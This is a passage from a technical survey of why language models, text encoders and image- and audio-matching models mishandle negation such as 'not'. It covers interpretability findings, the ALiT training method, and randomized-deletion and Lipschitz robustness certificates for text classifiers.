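Part of this gap comes from the difference in size between the edits. If any two different words are 1 apart, removing "no" from an n-word query moves it a W1 distance of 1/n, while replacing a two-word sound name moves it 2/n. The ratio is then 0.5, close to the 0.55 measured for CLAP. WAVE-7B moved less than expected from this calculation.

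Another comparison by Kuan and Lee better supports the regularity mismatch. They reworded each query without changing its meaning, by swapping the order of the wanted sounds and replacing "no" with "without". On average, this paraphrase was slightly further from the query than the affirmative version. Both edits change only one or two words, and reordering adds nothing to W1 when the token vectors carry no positions. The edits moved the vector by similar amounts, although only the affirmative version reversed what the query asked for.

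To see how this affects the search, Kuan and Lee made pairs of recordings that differed in one sound, where one recording contained the excluded sound Y and the other had a different sound in its place. The table shows how much higher the average similarity was for the recording with Y. The last column, calculated from these averages, shows how many times larger the change caused by "no" would have to be to reduce that lead to zero.

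| Model | Lead for "with Y" | Lead for "with no Y" | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP, average of five | 0.072 | 0.018 | 1.3 |
| WAVE-7B | 0.022 | 0.016 | 3.7 |

Adding "no" moved the average score in the right direction, but the models still preferred the recording that the query ruled out. In multiple-choice questions where the correct description included a negated sound, eight models chose correctly only 0.2 to 1.1 per cent of the time on one collection of recordings and 1.9 to 7.1 per cent on another, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

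### Matching texts with images

*Similarity Is Not Logic* reports a similar failure in CLIP, which matches texts with images, but the cause is different. Adding "not" shifts CLIP's text vectors by 31 per cent of their length, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95, much like the text encoders' values. A shift of that length could change an image's score by up to 0.31, but it lowered the average score of images that contained the concept by only 0.017 and raised the average score of the others by only 0.008. These changes are small mainly because most of the shift points in directions that hardly affect the match with an image.

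As a result, the queries "a X" and "no X" rank images in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. In a second test, CLIP scored pairs of images, one with X and one without, against the query "no X". It gave the image without X the higher score in only 11 per cent of pairs, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Five versions of CLIP that other groups had trained further, most of them on negated captions, scored between 9 and 19 per cent.

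The paper then split each query vector into a combination of the concepts' own vectors and a remainder. Magnifying the remainder for negated queries raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from about 12 to 66 per cent. Magnification did not help with "neither A nor B", because the remainder there pointed towards images that contained the concepts.

### New readouts and further training for encoders

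Cao tested whether the negation could be recovered by changing how the vectors are compared, without changing the vectors themselves. Cao calculated how much each coordinate contributed to making a sentence more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation, averaged this over training examples, and gave larger weights to the coordinates that contributed most. The method was tested on SemAntoNeg, the benchmark that combines negations with antonyms, where a model has to find the true paraphrase among three candidates. With weights from 200 training examples, the average accuracy of the eight encoders rose from 59 to 74 per cent. The accuracy of the best of three larger encoders built on language models rose from 82 to 87 per cent.

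The encoders therefore preserved more information about negation than plain cosine similarity captures. Cao's method can only rescale existing coordinates, so a readout that combines them freely might recover more of it.

Changing the comparison also helped the models that match texts with sounds or images, though unevenly. Kuan and Lee subtracted a fifth of the excluded sound's vector from the query's vector. This raised WAVE-7B's accuracy across all types of multiple-choice question from 43.5 to 54.5 per cent on one collection, but improved searches for recordings only slightly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* proposes scoring each concept separately and applying "not", "and" and "or" outside the network. This raised CLIP's accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of logical queries from 58 to 86 per cent without retraining, while the best retrained model reached 73 per cent.

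Further training can also move the vectors for a sentence and its negation apart. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used GPT-3.5 to write negated and hedged versions of 50,000 sentences. A hedged version expresses uncertainty, as in "I will probably go to school". They kept only sentences whose new versions stayed within an edit distance of 60, or about ten words. They then trained MPNet, an encoder related to BERT, to place each sentence closer to its hedged versions than to its negated ones. The table gives cosine similarities to the sentence "Global warming is real".

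| What the compared sentence claims | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The warming is made up | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| The evidence for it is too weak | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| It is certainly happening | 0.78 | 0.85 |

Before training, the flat denial was the closest of the three sentences. Training increased its distance from 0.62 to 1.10 and moved the agreeing sentence closer. MPNet's architecture did not change, so attention had not forced the contradictory pair to be close.

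NevIR is a search test that pairs contrasting queries and documents, and a model must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. After further training, MPNet's score rose from 8.1 to 40.6 per cent, but its average score on general search tests fell from 43.1 to 35.8. Truong and colleagues attribute such losses to forgetting, which often happens when a model trains further on a narrow task.

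Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 74 per cent on NevIR before any special training. It is far larger than MPNet, and it processes the query together with both documents, whereas an encoder compresses each text separately into one vector. Since both models rely on attention, the contrast suggests that much of the encoders' difficulty comes from compression and training goals.

### How "not" shifts the scores inside language models

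*How Language Models Process Negation* tested six open language models on 648 pairs of prompts, made by putting 162 questions into each of four templates. The prompts in each pair were identical except that one contained a negation, as in "An animal that is not an amphibian is a …". Each pair had two candidate answers, one correct for the positive prompt and the other for the negated one.

The paper compares the model's scores for these two candidates as the next word. The lead is the score of the positive prompt's answer minus the score of the negated prompt's answer. The model gets a negated prompt right if the lead is below zero. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the lead is smaller after the negated prompt than after the positive one, by any amount. If adding "not" lowers the lead from 4.0 to 3.6, the pair counts as sensitive, but the model still gets the negated prompt wrong.

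The table's last column gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention in the later layers. All values are percentages.

| Model | Positive prompts right | Negated prompts right | Sensitivity | Negated, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
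| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

Negation almost always moved the scores in the right direction, but in about half of the prompts it did not move them far enough to give the right preference. If we could scale up each change linearly, a large enough factor would give the right preference in every pair that counts as sensitive. These shortfalls agree with one part of the regularity mismatch, in which the output moves less than the task requires.

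The last column suggests that attention in the late layers, rather than smoothness, is a cause of the errors on negated prompts. From a chosen layer onwards, the researchers let each token attend only to itself and to the first token in the text, so attention in those layers could no longer bring in information from the rest of the prompt. This restriction is fairly mild, because on average 64 to 80 per cent of the last token's attention already went to these two positions. Accuracy on negated prompts still rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, so the late layers had been adding support for the wrong answer and offsetting part of the earlier correction. The paper reports results for each model's best starting layer, chosen on the same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat smaller on new ones.

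In versions of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then rose and levelled off. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage. The researchers suspect that attention heads in later layers learn to promote words that often occur together, such as "amphibian" and "frog", even when "not" comes before them.

The researchers also traced how Llama-3.1-8B reaches the right answer. Information about "not" reaches the negated word by the fourth layer, and attention around layer 14 then carries it to the last token. The researchers checked which vocabulary words each attention output made more or less likely, and had another language model label these words. For more than 80 per cent of the examples, at least one layer promoted words for the opposite of the negated concept, such as "solid" for "not gas". For more than 30 per cent, a layer also made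 words for the negated concept less likely. Disabling attention around layer 17 raised accuracy, so the correct mechanism and the competing one are in nearby layers.

### How often models repeat the original answer

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a much larger test with 105,048 examples. They negated questions about facts, logical puzzles and images from six existing collections, using "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". Many cities would be correct answers to "What is not the capital of Spain?", but "Madrid" would not.

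The test covered eight models and counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form. The table shows how often each model repeated its original answer after the question was negated. The last column shows how many of the changed answers were at least of the right kind, such as another city.

| Model | Original answer repeated, per cent | Changed answers of the right kind, per cent |
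|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7 | 95.3 |

As in the older fill-in-the-blank tests, the original answer could have a low probability and still rank first, but a user would still get a wrong answer.

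The six open models repeated an answer more often after the question was negated if they had been more confident of it in the original question. Smoothness could explain this, because if adding "not" can shift the scores by only a limited amount, a larger lead is harder to overturn. But the same would happen if "not" had a weak effect for any other reason, so the pattern does not show that smoothness is the cause.

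Smoothness explains other results less well. If every two different words are a distance of 1 apart, adding "not" to "What is the capital of Spain?" moves the input a W1 distance of 1/7, and replacing "Spain" with "France" moves it 1/6. A model that answers both the Spain and France questions correctly changes its answer from Madrid to Paris after the replacement. An edit of this size is therefore large enough to change the output, at least when it involves a word that the model has learned to rely on.

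Yoon and colleagues also found that models tend to favour one answer for negated questions of a given type. Models repeated their original answer more often when it was the favoured one. Gemma 3 12B changed 53 per cent of its answers when the original and favoured answers differed, and 34 per cent when they were the same.

The wording of a negation can also matter. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on questions such as whether something that will probably happen might happen. They worded the same negation in different ways, such as "incorrect" and "not correct", and accuracy differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning. Swapping one wording for the other should not change the answer, so in these cases the models responded too strongly to a small edit. Part of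 the effect may come from ordinary usage, since "Is it not probable that …?" often invites the answer "yes".

The consequences are more serious when a negation forbids something. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary of a 2026 audit by Elkins and Chun of how negation affects ethical decisions, open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77 per cent of the time under simple negation and 100 per cent of the time under compound negation. Either a failure to apply "not" or a general tendency to agree could produce those rates. Hasan and colleagues found that most of their 29 models leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Only nine did better than chance both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

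### The path from "not" to the last token

Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" changes an answer in four of the open models, using cases where the model had switched to a suitable alternative. They ran the original and the negated question, replaced the information carried by one attention path in one run with the information it carried in the other, and measured how much the scores of the two answers changed. Most of their detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B.

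"Not" affected the last token mainly through the words that set the type of answer, here "the capital of". Attention passed the effect to these words in layers 8 to 11, and from them to the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct path from "not" to the last token had little effect, about 1.3 per cent by the study's measure.

The signal changed the last token's vector in much the same way for every question. At layer 22, the changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 to their mean. Yoon and colleagues call this shared direction the negation signal. Subtracting it from the last token's vector in a slightly later layer restored the original answer in up to 49 per cent of cases. So the effect of "not" reached the vector where the model forms its answer, but as a general signal that did not yet specify an alternative.

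Three things then happened in the later layers:

- Some attention heads gave less weight to the words that identify the original answer, here "Spain".
- Other heads gave more weight to "the capital of", which raised the scores of cities in general.
- Certain neurons in the feed-forward networks raised the scores of particular favourites, such as "Paris".

The neurons tended to promote similar candidates even when the original answers differed. The candidates they promoted did not reliably change with the answer that the question ruled out, which explains why trouble arises when the most strongly promoted candidate is also the original answer.

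Adding "not" reduced the attention that one head in layer 31 gave to the words identifying the original answer, and the reduction was larger when the model correctly changed its answer. In those cases, attention fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent. When the model wrongly repeated its answer, attention still fell by more than half, from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent.

This drop probably arose because earlier layers had already changed the last token's query or the keys of the answer words. The exact insertion formula shows that "not" did not cause it simply by taking up attention. With a fixed query and fixed keys, an inserted token shrinks all other weights by the same factor, so "not" would have needed 76 per cent of the head's attention to reduce 36.3 per cent to 8.6 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with its weak direct path. Proposition 18 keeps the query fixed and covers only one layer, so it does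 not describe the effect of changes in earlier layers.

Yoon and colleagues also strengthened the correction in questions the model had got wrong. Doubling the changes that "not" caused in the selected neurons reduced the share of repeated answers from 100 to 59 per cent, while removing what the selected heads took from the answer words reduced it only to 95 per cent. In many of the failures, therefore, the correction had started but was too weak.

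Weakening the original answer matters more in this account than in *How Language Models Process Negation*, where building up the opposite was more prominent. The prompts may explain the difference, since "not gas" has natural opposites in "solid" and "liquid", while "not the capital of Spain" leaves almost every city possible. In both studies, the early layers attach the negation to nearby words, and the middle layers carry it to the last token.

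### Training a larger change

Yoon and colleagues used this diagnosis to design a training method named ALiT, for Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. It takes the change that the model already makes when it sees "not" and extends it:

target scores = original scores + β · (negated scores − original scores)

When β = 1, the target equals the model's current scores for the negated question. The method picks the smallest β ≥ 1 that makes another token outscore the original answer by a set fraction of the original lead.

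For example, suppose "Madrid" leads "Paris" by 4 in the original question and by 1.5 after "not", and the fraction is one half. "Paris" must then lead by 2, which requires β = 2.4. If the original lead were 8 and "not" still reduced it by 2.5, β would be 4.8. The more confident the model was in its original answer, the larger the change it has to learn. Training then fits the model to these targets and penalizes changes in its answers to ordinary questions.

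The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on questions from one of the six collections and compared ALiT with three existing methods. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer, as Hosseini and colleagues did with BERT. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model specific alternative answers, and DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The table gives results in per cent on the other five collections. Variety is 100 minus the share of the most common answer within each type of question.

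| Method | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Variety | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.9 | 96.6 | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| ALiT | 85.0 | 97.6 | 76.3 | 77.7 |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4 | 57.7 | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5 | 99.1 | 39.1 | 77.0 |
| DPO | 99.2 | 52.6 | 83.7 | 77.4 |

Every method made the model change its answer far more often, but unlikelihood training and DPO did so largely by producing answers of the wrong kind. For example, a model asked what is not the capital of Spain might reply "bicycle", which avoids "Madrid" but isn't a useful answer. After supervised fine-tuning, the model gave the right kind of answer but relied on a few stock replies.

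ALiT's result is the most informative about the regularity mismatch, because its targets only enlarge changes that the model was already making. In most cases the scores were already moving in a useful direction, and the same architecture could learn to move them further. Gemma's response to "not" was too small for the task, as the hypothesis holds, but the smoothness of attention did not determine its size.

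A stronger response to "not" does not necessarily mean a larger Lipschitz constant. The constant depends on the edit with the largest effect, and replacing "Spain" with "France" may already have a larger effect than "not" does after training. Yoon and colleagues did not measure the constant before and after training, so their experiment does not show whether it increased.

Lengthening the change helps less when the model's top-ranked alternative is the original answer, which it should reject. In a separate breakdown, the share of answers that changed in these cases rose from 34 to 40 per cent with ALiT and fell to 19 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. When the top-ranked alternative differed from the original answer, the share rose from 53 to 67 per cent with ALiT and to 95 per cent with supervised fine-tuning. Both ALiT figures are below its overall rate of 85 per cent, so the breakdown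 must select or weight the questions differently.

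## Certificates that an answer survives edits

A robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier's answer stays the same for every edit up to a stated size. That size can be the number of edits instead of the distance they move the token vectors. Some certificates work for transformers without any bound on attention, because they treat the model as a black box.

### Counting edits

Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. *CluCERT* (2025), a method for certifying language models against word substitutions, uses Hamming distance. The table compares both with W1, again treating any two different words as 1 apart and ignoring capitalization.

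| First text | Second text | Edit distance | Hamming distance | W1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old bridge is safe | The bridge is safe | 1 | None | 0.20 |
| The old bridge is safe | The old bridge is not safe | 1 | None | 0.17 |
| The old bridge is safe | The old bridge is dangerous | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| The old bridge is safe | Old bridge is safe now | 2 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Dog bites man | Man bites dog | 2 | 2 | 0 |
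| A text of 1,000 words | The same text with one word replaced | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the fourth row, removing "the" shifts every other word by one place, so all five positions differ, although two edits are enough to turn one text into the other. The last row shows the main difference from W1. One edit counts as 1 in a text of any length, whereas its W1 distance shrinks as the text grows. Edit distance also doesn't depend on what the words mean, so replacing every word of a long text with a near synonym gives a large edit distance, even though the W1 distance may be small.

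Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, relate Hamming distance to the vectors that represent a whole text. One common method places the vectors for all the words and their positions end to end in one long list. If r words change and no word vector moves further than δ, the whole list moves at most

√(δ² + … + δ²) = δ√r

Replacing four words can therefore move the list at most twice as far as replacing one. The position vectors cancel because substitutions don't change word positions. For TF-IDF, an older method based on word counts, Catellier and colleagues prove a bound proportional to r. Unless one word dominates the text, the bound is also inversely proportional to the text's length.

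### Voting over thinned copies

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023), in *RS-Del*, certify a classifier against all three kinds of edit by deleting tokens at random. Their method makes many copies of a text, deletes each token from each copy with probability p, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer. They also train the ordinary classifier on texts with tokens deleted, so that it can handle the gaps.

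To see why an edit can change the vote only so much, compare "The old bridge is safe" with "The old bridge is dangerous". Suppose the same random draws decide which positions to delete from both. With probability p, the last word disappears from both sentences. The two copies are then identical and get the same vote. The votes can differ only in the remaining share of cases, 1 − p. An inserted or deleted word works the same way, except that only one of the two texts contains it. After r edits, all the affected words disappear with probability pʳ, so if μ is the original vote share of the winning answer,

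new vote share ≥ μ − (1 − pʳ)

Huang and colleagues derive the same bound with a longer argument, which matches thinned copies using the longest sequence of tokens the two texts share.

The answer is safe as long as the right-hand side stays above a threshold ν. Solving for r gives the certified radius:

r = log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down

Users of the paper's method can favour some answers over others, which changes ν from its default of 1/2. With that default, a deletion probability of 0.9 and a vote share of 0.9, the formula gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so the radius is 4. Four edits leave a vote share of at least 0.9 − 1 + 0.656 = 0.556, while five could lower it to 0.490, which is below ν.

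Substitutions are the worst case. If an attacker only inserts r words, a share pʳ of the new copies loses all of them and becomes copies of the original, so the vote share is at least pʳμ. In the example, this certifies the answer against up to five insertions or, by a similar argument, fifteen deletions.

Computing the vote exactly would require running the model on every possible thinned copy, and the number of copies doubles with each token. The method therefore samples a few thousand copies and uses a cautious estimate of μ, so the certificate holds with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If 3,600 of 4,000 copies give the same answer, the cautious estimate is about 0.892, and the radius is still 4.

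The vote share is also a Lipschitz function of the text, because one edit changes it by at most 1 − p for any classifier. Brau and colleagues describe the corresponding result for images, where adding random noise before the vote gives the suitably rescaled vote share a Lipschitz constant that depends only on the noise level.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, treating each program file as a sequence of bytes. The table gives results on one of their two collections. The last column gives the radius for a unanimous vote, calculated from the formula.

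| Deletion probability, per cent | Accuracy, per cent | Median certified radius, bytes | Largest possible radius, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 98.9 | None | None |
| 90 | 97.1 | 6 | 6 |
| 99 | 98.1 | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5 | 96.5 | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9 | 83.7 | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or near its ceiling in every row, so the deletion probability limits the certificates more than disagreement among the copies does. Deleting 99.5 per cent of a file still leaves enough evidence to classify most files correctly. A radius of 128 bytes is meaningful for this task because, when the researchers ran a widely used set of detection rules on sample files, 83 per cent of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

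### Certificates for text classifiers

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, extend deletion voting to more than two answers and apply it to RoBERTa, a transformer. The edits now concern whole words. In the worst case every vote that the winner loses goes to the runner-up, so r edits can reduce the winner's lead by 2(1 − pʳ). If μ′ is the runner-up's share, the radius is

r = log((2 + μ′ − μ) / 2) / log p, rounded down

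If the top answer gets 0.9 of the votes and the runner-up gets 0.1, the radius is 4, as before. If the runner-up gets only 0.02 because the other votes are split among several answers, the radius rises to 5.

| Collection and task | Average words | Deletion probability, per cent | Accuracy without voting, per cent | Accuracy with voting, per cent | Median radius, words | Largest possible radius, words |
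|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, topic | 38 | 80 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 2 | 3 |
| IMDB, film review sentiment | 231 | 90 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Spam-assassin, spam | 228 | 90 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN, unreliable news | 270 | 90 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews, unreliable news | 385 | 95 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 8 | 13 |

The film reviews and the spam collection have texts of about the same length and use the same deletion probability, so RoBERTa sees about 23 words per copy in both. Those words are nearly always enough to recognise spam, but less often enough to tell whether a reviewer liked a film. With two possible answers, a radius of 6 requires at least 97 per cent of the vote, while a radius of exactly 2 means a share between 69 and 77 per cent. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell most on the reviews because sentiment can depend on single words such as "not".

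Voting also helped against attacks that made more edits than the certificates cover. TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews to 8 per cent without voting and 54 per cent with it.

A fixed deletion probability works best for texts of one length. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises this probability for longer texts, so that each copy of a long text keeps roughly as many words as a copy of an average-length one. For example, keeping 23 words out of 1,000 means deleting 97.7 per cent, which raises the largest possible radius for substitutions from 6 words to 29. Insertions and deletions need a more complicated proof, because they change the text's length and therefore the deletion probability. Across four text collections, the average certified radius was more than 50 per cent larger than with earlier methods.

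The remaining drawback is the amount of computation, since the experiments in *CERT-ED* used 5,000 runs of the model per text. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace the certification step with a test that takes a single run, such as checking whether the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using a sample of ordinary inputs. The guarantee then becomes an average over inputs. At most a chosen share of them, such as 5 per cent, will pass the test even though an attack has changed the answer. On ImageNet, the test certified 56 per cent of images, compared with 70 per cent for full voting. It took 51 runs per image, including those needed to choose the answer, instead of 2,000.

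### Lipschitz constants for edit distance

LipsLev, the method in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025), bounds how much one edit can change the scores of a convolutional classifier that reads text character by character. Dividing the top class's lead by this bound and rounding down gives the certified radius, the number of edits the answer is guaranteed to survive. This requires only a single run of the model and no voting.

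A convolutional layer slides a window along the text, multiplies each vector in the window by its own matrix and adds the results. If the window covers ten characters, substituting one character changes only ten outputs. The classifier then adds up the outputs at all positions, so the total change stays bounded however long the text is. Between layers the sequence consists of vectors instead of characters, and LipsLev measures changes with the ERP distance, an extension of edit distance. Substituting a vector costs the distance between the old and the new one, and inserting or deleting a vector costs its length. The bound multiplies three factors:

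- the largest length of any character's vector or distance between two of them
- for each layer, the sum of the norms of the window's matrices
- the distance between the final weights of the two competing answers

This product is a correct bound for substitutions but is too small for some insertions and deletions. Suppose two characters have the values 1 and −1, and the ten weights in the window alternate between 1 and −1. Negative outputs count as zero, as in the paper's classifiers. In a text of 19 alternating characters, the ten windows that contain the middle character contribute 50 to the score. If we delete that character, nine windows span the gap, and together they contribute 20. The score changes by 30, but the published bound is only 10 × 2 = 20. The proof accounts only for the deleted character, but closing the gap also moves its neighbours to different weights.

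To get useful radii, Abad Rocamora and colleagues divide each layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz constant during training, which lowers accuracy a lot. On AG-News, their best model classified 74.80 per cent of unedited texts correctly. It was both correct and certified against one character edit on 38.80 per cent of texts, and against two edits on 13.93 per cent. Despite the gap in the proof, direct tests do not contradict these totals. The researchers tried every possible single edit, up to about 86,000 per text, and the model stayed correct under all of them for 62.07 per cent of texts. An attack with two edits left 46.47 per cent correct. Testing all single edits took 29 seconds per text on average, compared with a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

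Attention has no fixed window, so one edited token can change the output at every position. Abad Rocamora and colleagues list three obstacles to extending such certificates to transformers. First, attention has no finite Lipschitz constant without further restrictions. Second, transformers do poorly on tasks where the input is single characters. Third, if the input is tokens instead, changing one character can change how the text splits into tokens, so the bound would also have to cover the tokenizer.

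No transformer version of LipsLev appears to exist as of late 2026. The July 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* presents LipsLev as the Lipschitz method for edit distance, and in October Brau and colleagues described it as a first step. Certificates for transformers against insertions and deletions therefore come from voting.

### When the certificate covers "not"

A certificate with a radius of one word covers every one-word edit, including the insertion of "not". If two texts are one edit apart and have different correct answers, a classifier that is right about both cannot have a valid certificate of radius 1 for either. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in *RS-Del*. "He loves cat" and "He hates cat" are each one word away from "He likes cat", so a sentiment classifier with a certificate for "He likes cat" must get at least one of the three wrong.

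Deletion voting makes this limit easy to calculate. With a deletion probability of 0.9, "not" is missing from nine copies in ten. If 90 per cent of the copies of "The old bridge is safe" vote for "safe", at least 81 per cent of the copies of "The old bridge is not safe" also vote for "safe". Inserting one word can change the answer only if the original vote share was below 0.5/0.9, or about 56 per cent. This holds even if the underlying classifier handles negation perfectly. One edit can move the vote share by at most 0.1, so smoothness forces the same answer in this example, which the known bounds for trained attention do not do.

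Counting edits in characters changes which edits fall inside the certified radius, but the radius can still include edits that change the meaning. Adding "not" and a space takes four character edits, more than LipsLev usually certifies. Turning "unsafe" into "safe" takes two, and turning "now" into "not" takes one. A Hamming certificate doesn't cover inserting "not", but it does cover replacing "safe" with "dangerous".

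For spam and malware, this insensitivity is mostly what the user wants. An attacker chooses edits to escape detection, and a fraudulent email is still fraudulent if its sender adds "not" somewhere. Insensitivity also suits topic classification, since an article about football is still about football after one of its sentences changes. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between fake news, which a classifier can recognise from features spread over the whole text, and sentiment, which may depend on one adjective.

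In malware detection, the certificate matters mainly for files classified as malicious, because nobody gains by making a harmless file look malicious. *RS-Del* therefore allows a lower voting threshold for "malicious". At a deletion probability of 99.5 per cent, this raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to up to 582 without loss of accuracy. If the vote is unanimous, a radius of 582 bytes corresponds to a threshold of about 5 per cent. A file then needs about 95 per cent of the vote to be classified as harmless, and the radius for that answer is at most 11 bytes.

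With instructions, by contrast, a one-word edit can require a different answer. "Delete the backups" and "Never delete the backups" differ by one word, so a filter that approves the first with a certificate of radius 1 must also approve the second. Models already repeat answers too often after a negation, and such a certificate would guarantee that error. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate of stability does not show that the answer is correct.

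One remedy is to restrict the edits that the certificate covers. *SAFER* (2020) gives each word a list of synonyms and certifies the answer only against substitutions from these lists. "Safe" may become "sound", but not "dangerous", as long as the lists exclude antonyms. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, even harmless ones. *When to Trust AI* (2023) reports a broader criticism from an earlier empirical study, in which models trained to withstand word substitutions still failed when the sentence structure or meaning changed. That study called for a semantic notion of robustness that includes simple negation and sarcasm.

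Deletion voting could also exempt a fixed list of words, such as "not" and "never", from deletion. The proof would still cover edits to all other words, but not edits that add or remove a listed word, so adding "not" could change the answer. Swapping a word for its antonym would still be a problem, because the proof could guarantee the same answer even though the meaning had changed. Also, in a copy with words deleted, "not" might end up next to a word it did not negate in the original.

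*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes testing for sensitivity as well as stability. For each text, the user lists some edits that preserve the meaning, such as synonyms, and others that change it, such as negations, different names or different quantities. The certificate compares how far each edit moves the text's vector:

gap = smallest squared movement for a meaning-changing edit − largest squared movement for a meaning-preserving edit

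A positive gap shows that every listed change of meaning moves the vector further than every listed rewording. For example, suppose a text's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with a paraphrase and 0.95 with a negation, values in the range that Cao measured for text encoders. The squared distances are 0.20 and 0.10, so the gap is −0.10 and the encoder fails the test. An encoder that gives every text the same vector is perfectly stable, but it also fails because its gap is 0. The certificate covers only the edits on the two lists, and someone has to decide which list each edit belongs on.
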